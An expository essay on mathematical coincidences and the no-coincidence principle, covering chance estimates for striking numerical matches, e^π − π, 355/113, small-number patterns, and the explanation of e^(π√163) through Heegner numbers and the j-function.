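# Mathematical coincidences and the principle that striking patterns have explanations

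## What mathematicians call a coincidence

A mathematical coincidence is a match or pattern among mathematical objects with no known explanation. Two well-known numbers may have the same digit in the same place, or one integer may appear in two apparently unrelated branches of mathematics. Mathematicians treat most of these matches as curiosities. Occasionally a match looks too good to be an accident, and the search for an explanation has sometimes produced a large body of new theory.

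People who go on such searches assume that very unlikely patterns have explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) named this assumption the no-coincidence principle in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* and used it to explain how mathematicians can hold strong and apparently sensible opinions about unproved statements.

The word "coincidence" covers a wide range, which examples show better than a definition does. The twelfth digit after the decimal point is 9 both in π, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter (3.141592653589…), and in e, the base of the natural logarithms (2.718281828459…). *Explaining coincidences*, by the philosopher Julio De Rizzo (2021), lists this match alongside the fact that Frank Ramsey and Arthur Schopenhauer had the same birthday. It credits the match to the American mathematician Philip Davis, whose 1981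 paper *Are There Coincidences in Mathematics?* is the usual starting point for the subject. According to an essay in Chinese by Wu Zhenkui, 吳 (2003), *數學中的巧合、聯繫與統一*, Davis's paper has π and e agreeing in places 13, 17, 18, 21 and 34, counting the digit before the decimal point as the first place. Hardly anyone looks for a reason for these matches. Two unrelated streams of random digits agree in about one place out of ten, so in 34 places chance alone would produce 3.4 matches on average, and five or more about one time in four.

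The near-equality of 2^10 and 10^3 is a different sort of case because only part of it has a known explanation. 2^10 is 1,024, which is 2.4 percent more than 1,000, and this is why computer engineers came to call 1,024 bytes a kilobyte. The two powers are close because log 2 / log 10, which is 0.30103…, is close to 3/10. A nineteenth-century theorem of Dirichlet guarantees that every irrational number has infinitely many fractions p/q within 1/q² of it, so some powers of 2 had to come close to powers of 10. For example, 2^93 is about 1 percent less than 10^28, and 2^196 is less than half a percent more than 10^59. For a fraction with denominator 10, however, the theorem's bound implies only that the two powers differ by no more than about 26 percent. Nobody has an explanation for why 2^10 and 10^3 are so much closer than that.

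Another example is 196,884 = 196,883 + 1, which is trivial as arithmetic. But 196,884 is a coefficient in a central function of number theory, and 196,883 is a dimension associated with the Monster, an enormous collection of symmetries. The explanation mathematicians eventually found for the match linked two subjects that had seemed far apart.

### True, surprising, explained

Whether a match is true, whether it is surprising, and whether it has a reason are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

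Calculation can show whether particular digits match, but a pattern that is supposed to go on forever is harder to settle. Another of Davis's examples, as Wu reports it, concerns whether 1141y² + 1 is a perfect square for any positive whole number y. No y up to 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) works, and anyone who had tested even a small part of that range might well conclude that none ever would. The first that does is y = 30,693,385,322,765,657,197,397,208. So a simple pattern can survive an enormous number of tests and still be false. The long delay has a known explanation, since equations of this type have a very large first solution when the continued fraction of the square root involved (here √1141) takes a long time to repeat.

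Surprise depends on what one expected beforehand. Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016) make this point in *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*, which discusses measured constants of nature that happen to lie near some simple combination of π and e. They argue that a surprise is meaningful only relative to a "null model", an account of what one would expect if nothing special were going on. Surprise also depends on what one knows. *Numerical Coincidences* (ThatsMaths, 2017) gives the example of the cosine of 355 radians, which is −0.9999999995 to ten places. This is surprising until one learns that 355/113 is an extremely good approximation to π. Then 355 is nearly 113π, and since the cosine of any odd multiple of π is exactly −1, the cosine of 355 should be very close to −1.

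This leaves the question of why 355/113 is so close to π. The philosopher Alan Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation*, uses this approximation, which is correct to six decimal places, as a standard case of a mathematical coincidence. Anyone can confirm it by computing π geometrically, computing 355/113 by long division, and comparing the results. Neither calculation uses any part of the other, and comparing them shows that the values match without giving any hint of why.

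The opposite also happens with e^(π√163), which lies within a million-millionth of a whole number. This is very surprising, but number theorists know the reason. By the definition above, it was a coincidence for anyone who met it without knowing the theory, and it stopped being one when they learned it. "Coincidence" in this sense depends on what people know as well as on the numbers, which greatly affects what the no-coincidence principle can claim.

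### Probability and facts that could not be otherwise

Words like "chance" and "unlikely" are hard to apply to mathematical facts because, unlike accidents in ordinary life, these facts could not have been different. The number 17 could never have had a divisor other than 1 and itself, and the twelfth decimal of π could never have been a 4. De Rizzo points out that this rules out the most natural definition of a coincidence, as two things that were unlikely to occur together. If a mathematical fact has a probability, it would seem to be 1.

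Gowers begins his answer with a coin that someone has tossed and covered with a hand. The coin has already landed one way or the other, but a person who hasn't looked can still sensibly give heads a probability of one half. His mathematical analogue uses the fact that about 7 percent of the whole numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime. He took five consecutive digits from deep inside 2^1200, which were 06441, and added them to 1,000,000 to get 1,006,441. Nothing in this procedure is random, but before checking, he thought it reasonable to say that the result had a 7 percent chance of being prime. The probability of a fixed mathematical statement can mean how often statements of that kind are true.

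The probability depends on which numbers we count as "of that kind". If Gowers had taken the last five digits of 2^1200 instead, his number would certainly have been even, and the correct probability would have been zero. Someone who knows more about how a number arose will put it in a narrower class and may get a quite different probability.

When he checked, 1,006,441 turned out to be prime, which had a 7 percent chance of happening. He called this "quite surprising" but did not look for an explanation, since events with a 7 percent chance happen all the time.

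### Proofs, heuristic arguments and reasons

A proof is a chain of deductions that starts from accepted axioms and leaves no room for doubt about its conclusion. Published proofs are seldom so complete. Gowers describes them as blueprints, detailed enough to convince experts that a full formal version exists, although computers have now checked formal versions of a growing number of proofs line by line. Mathematicians officially accept a statement only when somebody has proved it.

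Their private opinions are much more finely graded than that. In 2023, Gowers reported that mathematicians were extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and somewhat less sure of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are distributed. Speaking as a non-expert, he gave the Riemann hypothesis a chance of at least 90 percent. Such opinions help mathematicians find proofs. Someone trying to prove that P implies Q often looks for an intermediate statement R such that P implies R and R implies Q. There may be several candidates for R, and pursuing a false one can waste months. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) also notes that at every stage of building a proof, a mathematician has to guess which intermediate claims are likely to be true.

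Some of that confidence comes from heuristic arguments, which give good grounds for a statement without proving it. One of Gowers's examples concerns walks on an infinite square grid that never visit the same point twice. Physicists have an argument that the average distance of such a walk from its starting point after n steps grows like n^(3/4). Some of its steps are illegitimate by a mathematician's standards. In arguments of this kind, for instance, physicists derive a formula that includes the dimension of the space, then let the dimension shrink towards zero, although a dimension has to be a whole number. But the predictions are precise, computer experiments agree with them, and pure mathematicians have since derived the same n^(3/4) from a single plausible assumption about symmetry. Gowers says mathematicians are "extremely confident" of the answer.

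The kind of reason that matters for coincidences is an argument that makes a pattern expected instead of surprising. Such an argument need not be a proof, and some proofs don't make their results any less surprising. The philosopher William D'Alessandro notes in *Explanation in Mathematics* that mathematicians themselves distinguish proofs that explain a result from those that merely establish it. Baker illustrates the difference with a story, possibly apocryphal, about the schoolboy Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose class had to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. His classmates added them one at a time. Gauss paired them as 1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98 and so on, which gave him fifty pairs that each add up to 101, and he had the answer in seconds. Both methods prove that the total is 5,050, but only the pairing shows why it is exactly fifty times 101, and the same method works for the numbers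 up to 1,000.

The walks on the grid are the reverse case, since a heuristic argument makes n^(3/4) the expected answer but does not prove it. The match between the twelfth decimals of π and e can be proved by calculation, but no one knows a reason for it. Philosophers disagree about what exactly an argument must do to count as a reason, and some think it depends on whether the parts of a match can share a single proof.

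### The no-coincidence principle

If "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", Gowers writes, "then there is a reason for it". He also gives a wider version of this principle, the no-miracle principle, for striking facts that have no natural probability.

The principle describes the coincidence as only "apparently" outrageous because a match stops looking outrageous once somebody finds the reason for it. The principle is that a reason exists, but that reason may fall short of a proof, and it may not be known or found soon. So there can still be many coincidences in the sense defined above (matches with no *known* reason), including some outrageous ones.

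"Outrageous" is the vaguest word in the principle and also the most important. Without it, there would have to be a reason why 1,006,441 is prime, or why π and e share the digits they do. Wu does hope for a reason in the second case. He suggests that Euler's equation e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, which relates the two constants, might explain the shared digits if someone could work out how. This seems to ask too much of the principle. Unrelated digits would agree about as often as these do, so the agreement needs no explanation.

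Gowers bases the principle on a great deal of mathematical experience, not a proof, and mathematicians relied on it long before he named it. In 1954 George Pólya described a pattern of reasoning in which a conjecture becomes much more credible once someone confirms a consequence of it that would otherwise be very improbable. This reasoning makes sense only if one is unwilling to attribute the confirmation to luck. Mathematicians use the principle more routinely with Neil Sloane's database of integer sequences. A mathematician works out the first few terms of a sequence, finds that they match a sequence in the database from an unrelated problem, and guesses that the two sequences are identical. According to Gowers, this guess is often right, and the mathematician then tries to find out why.

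Davis asked the question directly in a 1981 paper, though according to Wu he never defined "coincidence" precisely. He gave many examples to illustrate that coincidences exist. He also saw that a Platonist, who believes that mathematical objects exist independently of us, might deny this and hold that "there are no coincidences in mathematics because all is ordained" (quoted by Baker). Wu's position in 2003 was already close to the no-coincidence principle. He thought that matches without an explanation would get one in time.

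The plainest early statement of the principle comes from Doron Zeilberger (2008), who opposed it. In *Opinion 90*, an essay on his website, he described "every coincidence must have a reason" as an unproved and unprovable belief that most mathematicians take for granted, and compared it to religious faith. He granted that the belief had led to a lot of deep mathematics, as well as a lot of wasted time, and that some matches, including the one behind 196,884, have explanations. But he thought it at least as likely that true coincidences, which he called "contingent beauty", are just as common. In one example, he gave "Just Because!" as the reason the block 1828 appears twice in a row in the opening digits of e, 2.718281828.

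## How surprising is a match?

Before looking for a reason behind a match, it makes sense to estimate how likely the match was to turn up by chance. This starts with a random model, which treats fixed mathematical objects as if someone had drawn them at random. For the decimals of π, the model might be a ten-sided die. The model gives the chance probability, which is the probability of this particular match. The estimate is the chance probability multiplied by the number of opportunities, which are all the matches one could have noticed and found equally striking.

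The product is the number of such matches to expect by chance. If it is around 1 or higher, the match needs no explanation. If it is one in a million, the random model is probably wrong, and when that model is wrong, the match usually has an explanation.

People often judge a coincidence without counting how many other matches could have occurred. *The Math of Suspicious Coincidences*, a blog post, gives an example. The Great Pyramid at Giza stands on the line of latitude 29.9792458° north, and the speed of light is 299,792,458 metres per second. The pyramid is about 0.2 km wide and latitudes span about 20,000 km from pole to pole, so the probability of this match by chance is about 1 in 100,000. But the post counts about 50 famous places and 25 famous constants. Each constant gives about eight lines on a map, because one can shift the decimal point and choose north, south, east or west.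 That makes 200 lines and 10,000 pairs of a place with a line, and the chance that at least one pair matches this well is 9.5 percent. Someone looking for coincidences could also have tried heights, distances or dates.

In 1989, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller called this general point the law of truly large numbers. With a large enough sample, almost any outrageous thing is likely to happen. CHANCE, a university statistics course, uses the law to show why the enormous odds that newspapers report for odd events are less impressive than they seem. In a city of eight million people, something with a one-in-a-million chance of happening to each person on a given day should happen to about eight people every day.

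The number of possible matches grows this fast only when anything on one list may match anything on the other. In the blog post's hypothetical example, the longitude of Isaac Newton's birthplace agrees with the gravitational constant to five figures. Newton is already associated with that constant, so there are only a few dozen comparable pairs to try, and the match would be hard to dismiss. Several matches between the same two things are much harder to attribute to luck than one. If the latitude of the place where he died also agreed with the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface to four figures, the chance of both matches arising by luck would be about one in a billion.

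### Digits and expressions

In mathematics, the opportunities for coincidence are often formulas. A formula unrelated to a given number has about a 1 in 10^k chance of agreeing with it to k digits, so one such match among roughly 10^k formulas of similar length needs no explanation.

The computational scientist William Press (2009), in *Seemingly Remarkable Mathematical Coincidences Are Easy to Generate*, built such matches on purpose. One of them is

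π ≈ (12 / log 889)² + e^(−4),

with an error of about 2 × 10^(−16). (The logarithm is the natural one.) Another is

1/π ≈ (3√3/10) × (5 − √(10 / (13 − 6∛9))),

with an error of about 2 × 10^(−19), which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect. As far as anyone knows, both are accidents.

Press found the second formula without having to try 10^19 of them. His program wrote N random expressions, sorted them by value and compared neighbours. N expressions form about N²/2 pairs, so the closest pair should differ by a proportion of roughly Δ/N², where Δ, about 5 here, measures how widely the values spread. If the program repeats this M times, the best difference should be about Δ/(MN²), which is 5 × 10^(−18) for N = 10^8 and M = 100. In practice Press typically got 10^(−16) or 10^(−17), so the formula for 1/π was a lucky find even for his search. An ordinary desktop computer can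 do all this in about a billion operations.

The formulas are also longer than they look. Press's alphabet has 25 symbols: the whole numbers from 1 to 13, e, π, the four operations of arithmetic, and six functions such as the square root. A typical expression contained nine arithmetic operations, which takes at least 19 symbols. There are about 4 × 10^26 strings of that length, far more than there are 19-digit numbers, though many of the strings are meaningless or duplicates. Press concluded that none of his matches is surprising "in an information theoretic sense", because each formula uses more symbols than the number of decimal digits it reproduces.

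The same trade-off shows up in matches that people find by hand. Weisstein's encyclopedia article *e Approximations* lists e ≈ 163^(32/163), which takes eight digits to write and gets six right. Wolfram's *Fine Structure Conjectures* compares formulas proposed for the fine-structure constant, a measured number in physics close to 1/137. The more accurate formulas are generally more complicated, and none is both short and precise, as one would expect if they were all accidents.

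### Six 9s in π

Six 9s in a row appear surprisingly early in the decimals of π. The writer Douglas Hofstadter recalled in 1985 that as a teenager he hoped to memorise π up to that point, so that he could recite the 9s and then say "and so on!"

The run begins at the 762nd decimal place, as OEIS (the online version of Sloane's database) and MathWorld's *Feynman Point* both state, and ends at the 767th. Gowers puts its start at the 768th digit, probably because the last 9 is the 768th digit if one counts the 3 before the decimal point.

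Mathematicians believe, though nobody has proved it, that π is a normal number, one in whose digits every block of a given length occurs equally often in the long run. Random digits are therefore the obvious model. A given six-digit block has one chance in a million of starting at any given place, and there are 762 places where it could start by the 762nd decimal, so the chance probability is about 0.08 percent. (For 999999 itself it is nearer 0.07 percent, because runs of a repeated digit can overlap and so tend to come in clumps.)

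The opportunities are harder to pin down, since 777777 or 123456 would have struck people too. The expected number of striking blocks depends on how far one extends the list:

| Blocks that count as striking | How many | Expected by the 762nd decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 999999 only | 1 | 0.0008 |
| Any digit six times | 10 | 0.008 |
| Also 123456, 987654 and other runs up or down | 20 | 0.015 |
| Also 121212 and other alternating pairs | 110 | 0.08 |
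| Also 123123 and other repeated triples | 1,100 | 0.84 |

The last row counts too many blocks as striking. π has 209209 starting at its 326th decimal and 305305 at its 365th, and neither is famous. If the list stops at 110 blocks, something as striking as the six 9s had about one chance in twelve of appearing so early in π. People also look at the digits of other constants, which raises the chance of finding such a block somewhere. Gowers seems right that the run is surprising but "not surprising enough to demand an explanation".

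The later digits support it. Random digits should produce about two runs of six equal digits by decimal 222,299, and π has three, starting at decimals 762, 193,034 and 222,299. If something in π favoured such runs, their surplus should grow with more digits, but it doesn't.

### The case of e^π − π

The number e^π − π is 19.99909998, which is 0.0009 short of 20. *Almost Integer*, an old encyclopedia entry, reports that Sloane, John Conway and Simon Plouffe all noticed this around 1988 and that no satisfying explanation was known. ProofWiki's *Gelfond's Constant minus Pi* calls it "nothing more than an amusing coincidence".

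A random number lies within 0.0009 of a whole number about one time in 556. There are roughly a hundred ways to combine e and π using three constants, counting repeats, so the expected number of matches this good is about 0.18. Luck alone would produce at least one about one time in six, so the four-step estimate gives no reason to look for an explanation, though a partial one exists.

It comes from the theta function, Θ(t), which is the sum of e^(−πn²t) over all whole numbers n, positive, negative and zero. The function satisfies Θ(t) = Θ(1/t)/√t. This follows from a theorem called the Poisson summation formula, which equates the sum of a suitable function over the whole numbers with the sum of its Fourier transform (the function rewritten in terms of frequencies). The bell curve e^(−πx²) is its own Fourier transform, and squeezing it by a factor of √t stretches the transform by the same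 factor. The blog *Today I Learned* gives the rest of the derivation. Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

4π Σ n² e^(−πn²) = Σ e^(−πn²),

where both sums still run over all whole numbers. The term n = 0 contributes nothing on the left and 1 on the right. Every other term occurs twice, once for n and once for −n. Collecting the terms gives

Σ (8πk² − 2) e^(−πk²) = 1, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

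These terms shrink quickly. The first is 0.999656, the second is 0.000344, and the third is about 10^(−10). Keeping only the first gives (8π − 2)e^(−π) ≈ 1, or e^π ≈ 8π − 2. Subtracting π from both sides gives e^π − π ≈ 7π − 2. Since π is close to 22/7, 7π is close to 22, so e^π − π is close to 20.

According to MathWorld, the number theorist Noam Elkies had used these steps in lecture notes by 1998, and A. Doman made them more widely known in 2023. For most of the time in between, reference works still described the match as unexplained.

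The argument accounts for less of the accuracy than it appears to. The approximation 8π − 2 falls short of e^π by 0.00795, and 7π falls short of 22 by 0.00885. Putting the two together,

e^π − π = 20 − 0.00885 + 0.00795 = 20 − 0.00090.

The two errors nearly cancel, which makes the final match about ten times better than either approximation. The theta identity makes the correction of 0.00795 positive, because all the later terms in the sum are positive, but there is no known connection between its size and the error in 22/7. A random amount between 0 and 0.00885 would cancel the other error this well about one time in ten. *Today I Learned* treats the cancellation as a numerical coincidence, and MathWorld notes that using 22/7 has no mathematical significance here beyond making the formula simple.

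The original one-in-556 coincidence therefore leaves a surprise of about one in ten. The rest arises because 22/7 is close to π. A randomly chosen number in place of 7π would lie within 0.00885 of a whole number about one time in 56, and 56 times 10 is roughly 556. The identity replaces an unfamiliar near-integer, e^π − π, with a familiar one, 7π. For people who already know that 22/7 is a good approximation to π, only the cancellation remains surprising, and it is about as surprising as Gowers's 7 percent prime.

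The theta identity is much more useful if we keep the second term of the sum, which gives e^(4π) − (8π − 2)e^(3π) ≈ 32π − 2. This is correct to about 0.00003, and the identity explains all of that accuracy. *Today I Learned* shows how to produce further approximations in the same way.

A small accident can also look like a huge one. MathWorld gives cos(π cos(π cos(ln(π + 20)))), which differs from −1 by only 4 × 10^(−35). The only coincidence here is that e^π is close to π + 20, which makes the logarithm of π + 20 close to π. The cosine curve is flat there, so an input that misses π by x gives an output that misses −1 by only about x²/2. Each further cosine squares the error again, apart from a constant factor. The same flatness explains why cos 355 is so close to −1, as well as the cruder cos 22 ≈ −0.99996 that ThatsMaths gets from 22/7. A random model that treated these outputs as evenly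 spread would get the probability of a chance match wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### 355/113 and the number 292

The fraction 355/113 exceeds π by only 0.00000027. The usual explanation uses the continued fraction of π, which one gets by taking off the whole-number part, turning the remainder upside down, and repeating:

π = 3 + 1/(7 + 1/(15 + 1/(1 + 1/(292 + …)))).

Stopping after the 7 gives 22/7, and stopping after the 1 gives 355/113. The error of the resulting fraction p/q is roughly 1/(a × q²), where a is the first term left out. For 355/113 that term is 292, so the error is about 1/(292 × 113²), which is indeed 0.00000027. This is nearly 300 times smaller than the 1/q² bound in Dirichlet's theorem.

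Press thinks 22/7 and 355/113 differ in kind from his own manufactured formulas, because they at least come from a mathematical property of π. He is right that the continued fraction adds something, since it produces the good fractions in order, without any search, and shows that 355/113 is unusually good for its size. But the large term 292, which comes just after the terms that give 355/113, is nearly a restatement of how close that fraction is to π. We find the 292 by taking the reciprocal of what remains of π after the earlier terms, so a large term at that point and a good fraction just before it are the same fact in two notations. An explanation would have to give a reason to expect a large term there. Such reasons exist for some numbers. For example, mathematicians have proved that the continued fraction of e follows the simple pattern 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 4, 1, 1, 6 and so on. Nobody has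 found a pattern in the continued fraction of π.

The 292 in π's continued fraction may need no explanation. For a randomly chosen number, a given term has about a 0.5 percent chance of being 292 or more, so the chance that at least one of the first four terms after the whole-number part is this large is about 2 percent. Mathematicians have examined the continued fractions of many constants, and some were bound to have a large term early on. For example, OEIS lists 591 as the sixth term after the whole-number part of e^π.

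### Too few small numbers

Accidental matches are especially common among small whole numbers. Guy (1988) stated this as a mock law in *The Strong Law of Small Numbers*: "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them." The paper gives 35 examples of patterns that appear in the first few cases, many of which fail later.

MathWorld's *Small Number* lists some of Guy's examples of how many small numbers have special properties. Ten of the first hundred numbers are squares, and a quarter of the numbers below 100 are primes. Below 10, every number except 6 is a power of a prime (counting 1), and about half are Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …, where each term is the sum of the previous two). Because small numbers belong to so many sequences, two unrelated sequences that start with small numbers will often start alike.

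In one of Guy's examples, as MathWorld reports it, rounding up e^((n−1)/2) for n = 0, 1, 2, … gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The next result is 91, where the Fibonacci sequence has 89. The ten matches are weaker evidence of a connection than they seem, because they are far from independent. Before rounding, each term of the first sequence is √e, or about 1.649, times the previous one, and the ratio between successive Fibonacci numbers settles down to about 1.618. Sequences with such similar growth rates stay close for a while, and rounding hides the differences until the numbers get large enough.

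When someone looks up a sequence in Sloane's database, as the first section described, agreement on one twelve-digit term is much better evidence than agreement on a string of single-digit ones. PrimePages' *law of small numbers* quotes one of Guy's slogans, "Capricious coincidences cause careless conjectures," and advises looking for a proof, or at least a heuristic argument, before making a conjecture.

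Zeilberger thinks that true coincidences are common, but in a 2016 position paper he argued that people should not overstate Guy's cautionary tales. There is a good case for this, since Guy chose the examples because they mislead, and they therefore cannot show how often a pattern in the first ten cases turns out to be false.

### Counting after the fact

One can object that nobody listed the striking six-digit blocks before looking at π. The table above gives values from 0.0008 to 0.84 for the same six 9s, depending on the list. Someone who wants the run to be meaningful can pick a short list, and a sceptic can keep adding blocks until the run is no longer surprising. *The Math of Suspicious Coincidences* allows for this by assuming that people choose the most extreme match from about ten categories of coincidence, but the figure of ten is a guess.

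The length of a pattern's shortest description limits how many other patterns are at least as simple. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) descriptions of L or fewer bits, so a pattern that takes L bits to describe has fewer than 2^(L+1) such rivals, whatever anyone happens to find striking. If the probability of the pattern arising by chance is far below 1 in 2^(L+1), it remains surprising even after allowing for all of them.

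In *Simplicity, Complexity, Unexpectedness, Cognition, Probability, Information* (2008), the cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles has a similar theory of why coincidences impress people. He measures unexpectedness as the complexity of producing an event minus the complexity of describing it. One of his examples is that Abraham Lincoln won election to Congress in 1846 and John F. Kennedy in 1946. A gap of 87 years would have impressed people less, because 100 is a simpler number than 87. The coincidence is also more impressive because both presidents are famous, and it takes less information to pick out a famous president than an obscure one.

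Gowers defines a miracle in much the same way, as an outcome that was very unlikely beforehand and has a very simple description. The six digits of π starting at the 20th decimal are 626433, and he says this is no miracle, though each block had one chance in a million. The block 000000 would have been surprising, and 246810 somewhat less so. He also imagines counting the ways to write some large even number as the sum of two primes and finding that four of the last six digits of the total are 5s. That is unlikely too, but it is not a miracle because there are "just too many descriptions of about that level of complexity".

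The six 9s have a chance probability of 0.08 percent, or 10.4 bits. Picking one block from a list of 110 takes 6.8 bits, which leaves 3.6 bits, or a probability of one in twelve again. Measuring the description's length is the same calculation as counting the opportunities, but one can choose the description language before seeing the match.

The choice of language still matters, because any pattern is short in a language designed to have a word for it. Gowers notes that many mathematicians would use Kolmogorov complexity here, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given sequence. But he thinks the miracles of ordinary mathematics have simpler patterns than a short program would guarantee, and deciding which descriptions are natural is itself hard. Press calls the space he searched "fundamentally aesthetic, not mathematical", because he kept formulas that looked good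 and threw away about a hundred that were equally accurate. A surprise of only a few bits, as with the six 9s or e^π − π, can disappear when the language changes.

A more practical check for formulas is to compute more digits. MathWorks' *Find Almost Integers with High-Precision Arithmetic* warns that PSLQ, a standard algorithm that looks for whole-number relations among constants, can report false relations because of near-integers, and that more precise inputs make its results more trustworthy. Press's formula for π fails at around the 16th decimal. If a relation found using 15 digits also holds for the next 50, it has passed a test that was set in advance and gave it only one chance to match.

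A few matches stay surprising however one counts. In Press's notation, e^(π√163) takes seven symbols, with the digits of 163 written separately. His 25 symbols form about 6.1 billion strings of that length, most of them meaningless. Even if all of them were valid formulas, the chance that any would come as close to a whole number as e^(π√163) does is less than one in a hundred.

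## Why e^(π√163) is almost an integer

The number e^(π√163) is

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925007…

e^(π√163) falls short of a whole number by about 7.5 × 10^(−13). A calculator working to fewer than 30 significant digits will display it as a whole number. A randomly chosen number comes this close to a whole number about once in 670 billion tries.

Charles Hermite first noticed that e^(π√163) is almost an integer while studying equations that relate elliptic functions to one another. His *Sur la théorie des équations modulaires* (1859) gives e^(π√43) as 884,736,743.9997775… and states that the decimals of e^(π√163) would begin with twelve 9s.

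The number's usual name, Ramanujan's constant, comes from a hoax. In *Scientific American* for April 1975, Martin Gardner reported that e^(π√163) was exactly a whole number. He wrote that Srinivasa Ramanujan had conjectured this and that "John Brillo" of the University of Arizona had proved it in 1974 (quoted in Baker 2020, *An April Fools' Day to Remember*). The name Brillo is a play on that of the number theorist John Brillhart. Gardner admitted the hoax in July 1975. According to MathWorld's *Ramanujan Constant*, Simon Plouffe later coined the constant's name. Ramanujan's 1914 paper does contain near-integers, including e^(π√58), but not this one.

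### Heegner numbers

The explanation starts with prime factors. A whole number breaks into primes in only one way, so 12 is 2 × 2 × 3 and no other product of primes. This can fail if we enlarge the whole numbers by adding the square root of a negative number. Adding √−5 gives the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole, and there 6 has two factorizations:

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

None of these four factors breaks down any further.

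The corresponding system for √−163 consists of the numbers a + bτ, where τ = (1 + √−163)/2. Despite the fraction, τ counts as an integer because it solves x² − x + 41 = 0, and number theorists count as an integer any solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. Factorization is unique in this system.

The same holds for √−d when d is 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 or 163, and for no other d without a repeated prime factor. Mathematicians call these nine the Heegner numbers. Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured that the list was complete. Kurt Heegner published a proof in 1952, but it had a gap. In 1966 Harold Stark and Alan Baker (not the philosopher quoted earlier) found independent proofs, and Stark later showed that Heegner's gap was minor.

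The class number of a system measures how badly unique factorization fails, and it equals 1 when factorization is unique. It also has a geometric meaning. The numbers a + bτ form a grid when plotted in the plane, with the real part across and the imaginary part up. Multiplying any point of the grid by any number in the system gives a point of the grid. Grids of other shapes may also have this property for the same system, and the class number is the number of all the shapes that do, ignoring size and rotation. There are two for √−5 but only one for √−163.

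### The j-function

The j-function assigns a number to each shape of grid. Any grid can be scaled and rotated so that the points 1 and τ generate it, where τ is above the horizontal axis. The grid's number is then j(τ). Two grids have the same number exactly when they have the same shape.

The points 1 and τ + 1 generate the same grid as 1 and τ, so j has the same value at τ + 1 as at τ. Mathematicians can therefore write it as a series in powers of q = e^(2πiτ):

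j = 1/q + 744 + 196,884q + 21,493,760q² + 864,299,970q³ + …

All the coefficients are whole numbers, and 196,884 later provided a clue to the Monster. When τ is far above the real axis, q is tiny, so j is almost exactly 1/q + 744.

In *The miracle of 163*, Lieven Le Bruyn credits Leopold Kronecker with this theorem, from 1857. At the τ belonging to √−d, j is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients and leading coefficient 1, and the lowest possible degree of such a polynomial is the class number. If the class number is 1, the polynomial is x − N for some integer N, so j is an integer.

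We can see roughly why j solves such an equation from the grid for √−163. Multiplying all the grid's points by τ gives a sub-grid of the same shape that contains one in every 41 of the original points. Every grid has exactly 42 sub-grids that keep one point in 41, and the j-values of those 42 are the solutions of a single equation. The coefficients of that equation are polynomials in the original grid's j-value, and these polynomials have whole-number coefficients because the series for j does. One of the 42 sub-grids has the same shape as the original, and therefore the same j-value, so the original's j-value solves its own equation. Substituting it for the unknown gives an equation in j alone with whole-number coefficients, and the leading coefficient turns out to be 1 or −1.

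Lin's *Complex Multiplication and Elliptic Curves* proves by a similar argument that j solves an equation with whole-number coefficients, then cites a deeper theorem for the equation's degree. Multiplying together the factors x − j, one for each shape of grid that the system allows, gives a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The number 15, which is not a Heegner number, has two shapes, and the product is x² + 191,025x − 121,287,375. *An Introduction to Modular Forms* (2018) gives one value of j as (−191,025 − 85,995√5)/2, which is not a whole number. The number 163 has only one shape, so the product is x − j and j must be a whole number.

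### Putting in the numbers

For τ = (1 + √−163)/2, the exponent 2πiτ is πi − π√163. Since e^(πi) = −1,

q = −e^(−π√163),

which is about −3.8 × 10^(−18). The value of j at this point is −640,320³. Substituting both into the series gives

−640,320³ = −e^(π√163) + 744 − 196,884/e^(π√163) + …

and rearranging gives

e^(π√163) = 640,320³ + 744 − 196,884/e^(π√163) + …

The first two terms add up to 262,537,412,640,768,744. The third is 196,884 divided by about 2.625 × 10^17, or 7.499 × 10^(−13), which is the observed gap. The next term is about 3 × 10^(−28).

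Kronecker's theorem guarantees that j is a whole number but doesn't give its value. To find it, one can add up the first few terms of the series and round to the nearest whole number. Hermite did this for 43 by rounding e^(π√43) up to 884,736,744 and subtracting 744, which leaves 884,736,000, or 960³. The proof that j is whole doesn't use the decimals of e^(π√163), so it isn't circular to use the near-integer to find j's value. Nobody has a similar independent explanation for the 292 in the continued fraction of π.

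The same calculation works for the other large Heegner numbers:

| d | Nearest whole number | e^(π√d) | Shortfall | Chance that a random number comes as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 96³ + 744 | 885,479.7777… | 0.222 | 44 percent |
| 43 | 960³ + 744 | 884,736,743.999777… | 2.23 × 10^(−4) | 1 in 2,200 |
| 67 | 5,280³ + 744 | 147,197,952,743.99999866… | 1.34 × 10^(−6) | 1 in 370,000 |
| 163 | 640,320³ + 744 | 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925… | 7.50 × 10^(−13) | 1 in 670 billion |

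In every row the shortfall is 196,884/e^(π√d), to the accuracy shown. It shrinks as d grows because e^(π√d) gets larger. The case of 19 would not stand out without the others. For the smaller Heegner numbers, the later terms of the series are too big to ignore. The largest Heegner number is 163, so it gives the closest match of this kind.

The numbers in the second column are all cubes, which also needs explaining, since only about one whole number in 1.2 trillion is a cube at the size of 640,320³. They are cubes because the cube root of j is also a whole number at these points when 3 does not divide d. As a result, the cube root of e^(π√163) − 744 is even closer to a whole number than e^(π√163) is. *An Introduction to Modular Forms* puts it within 10^(−24) of 640,320. Hermite noticed another regularity, equivalent to the fact that adding 1,728 to any of the four cubes gives d times a perfect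 square. For example, 96³ + 1,728 = 19 × 216², and 640,320³ + 1,728 = 163 × 40,133,016².

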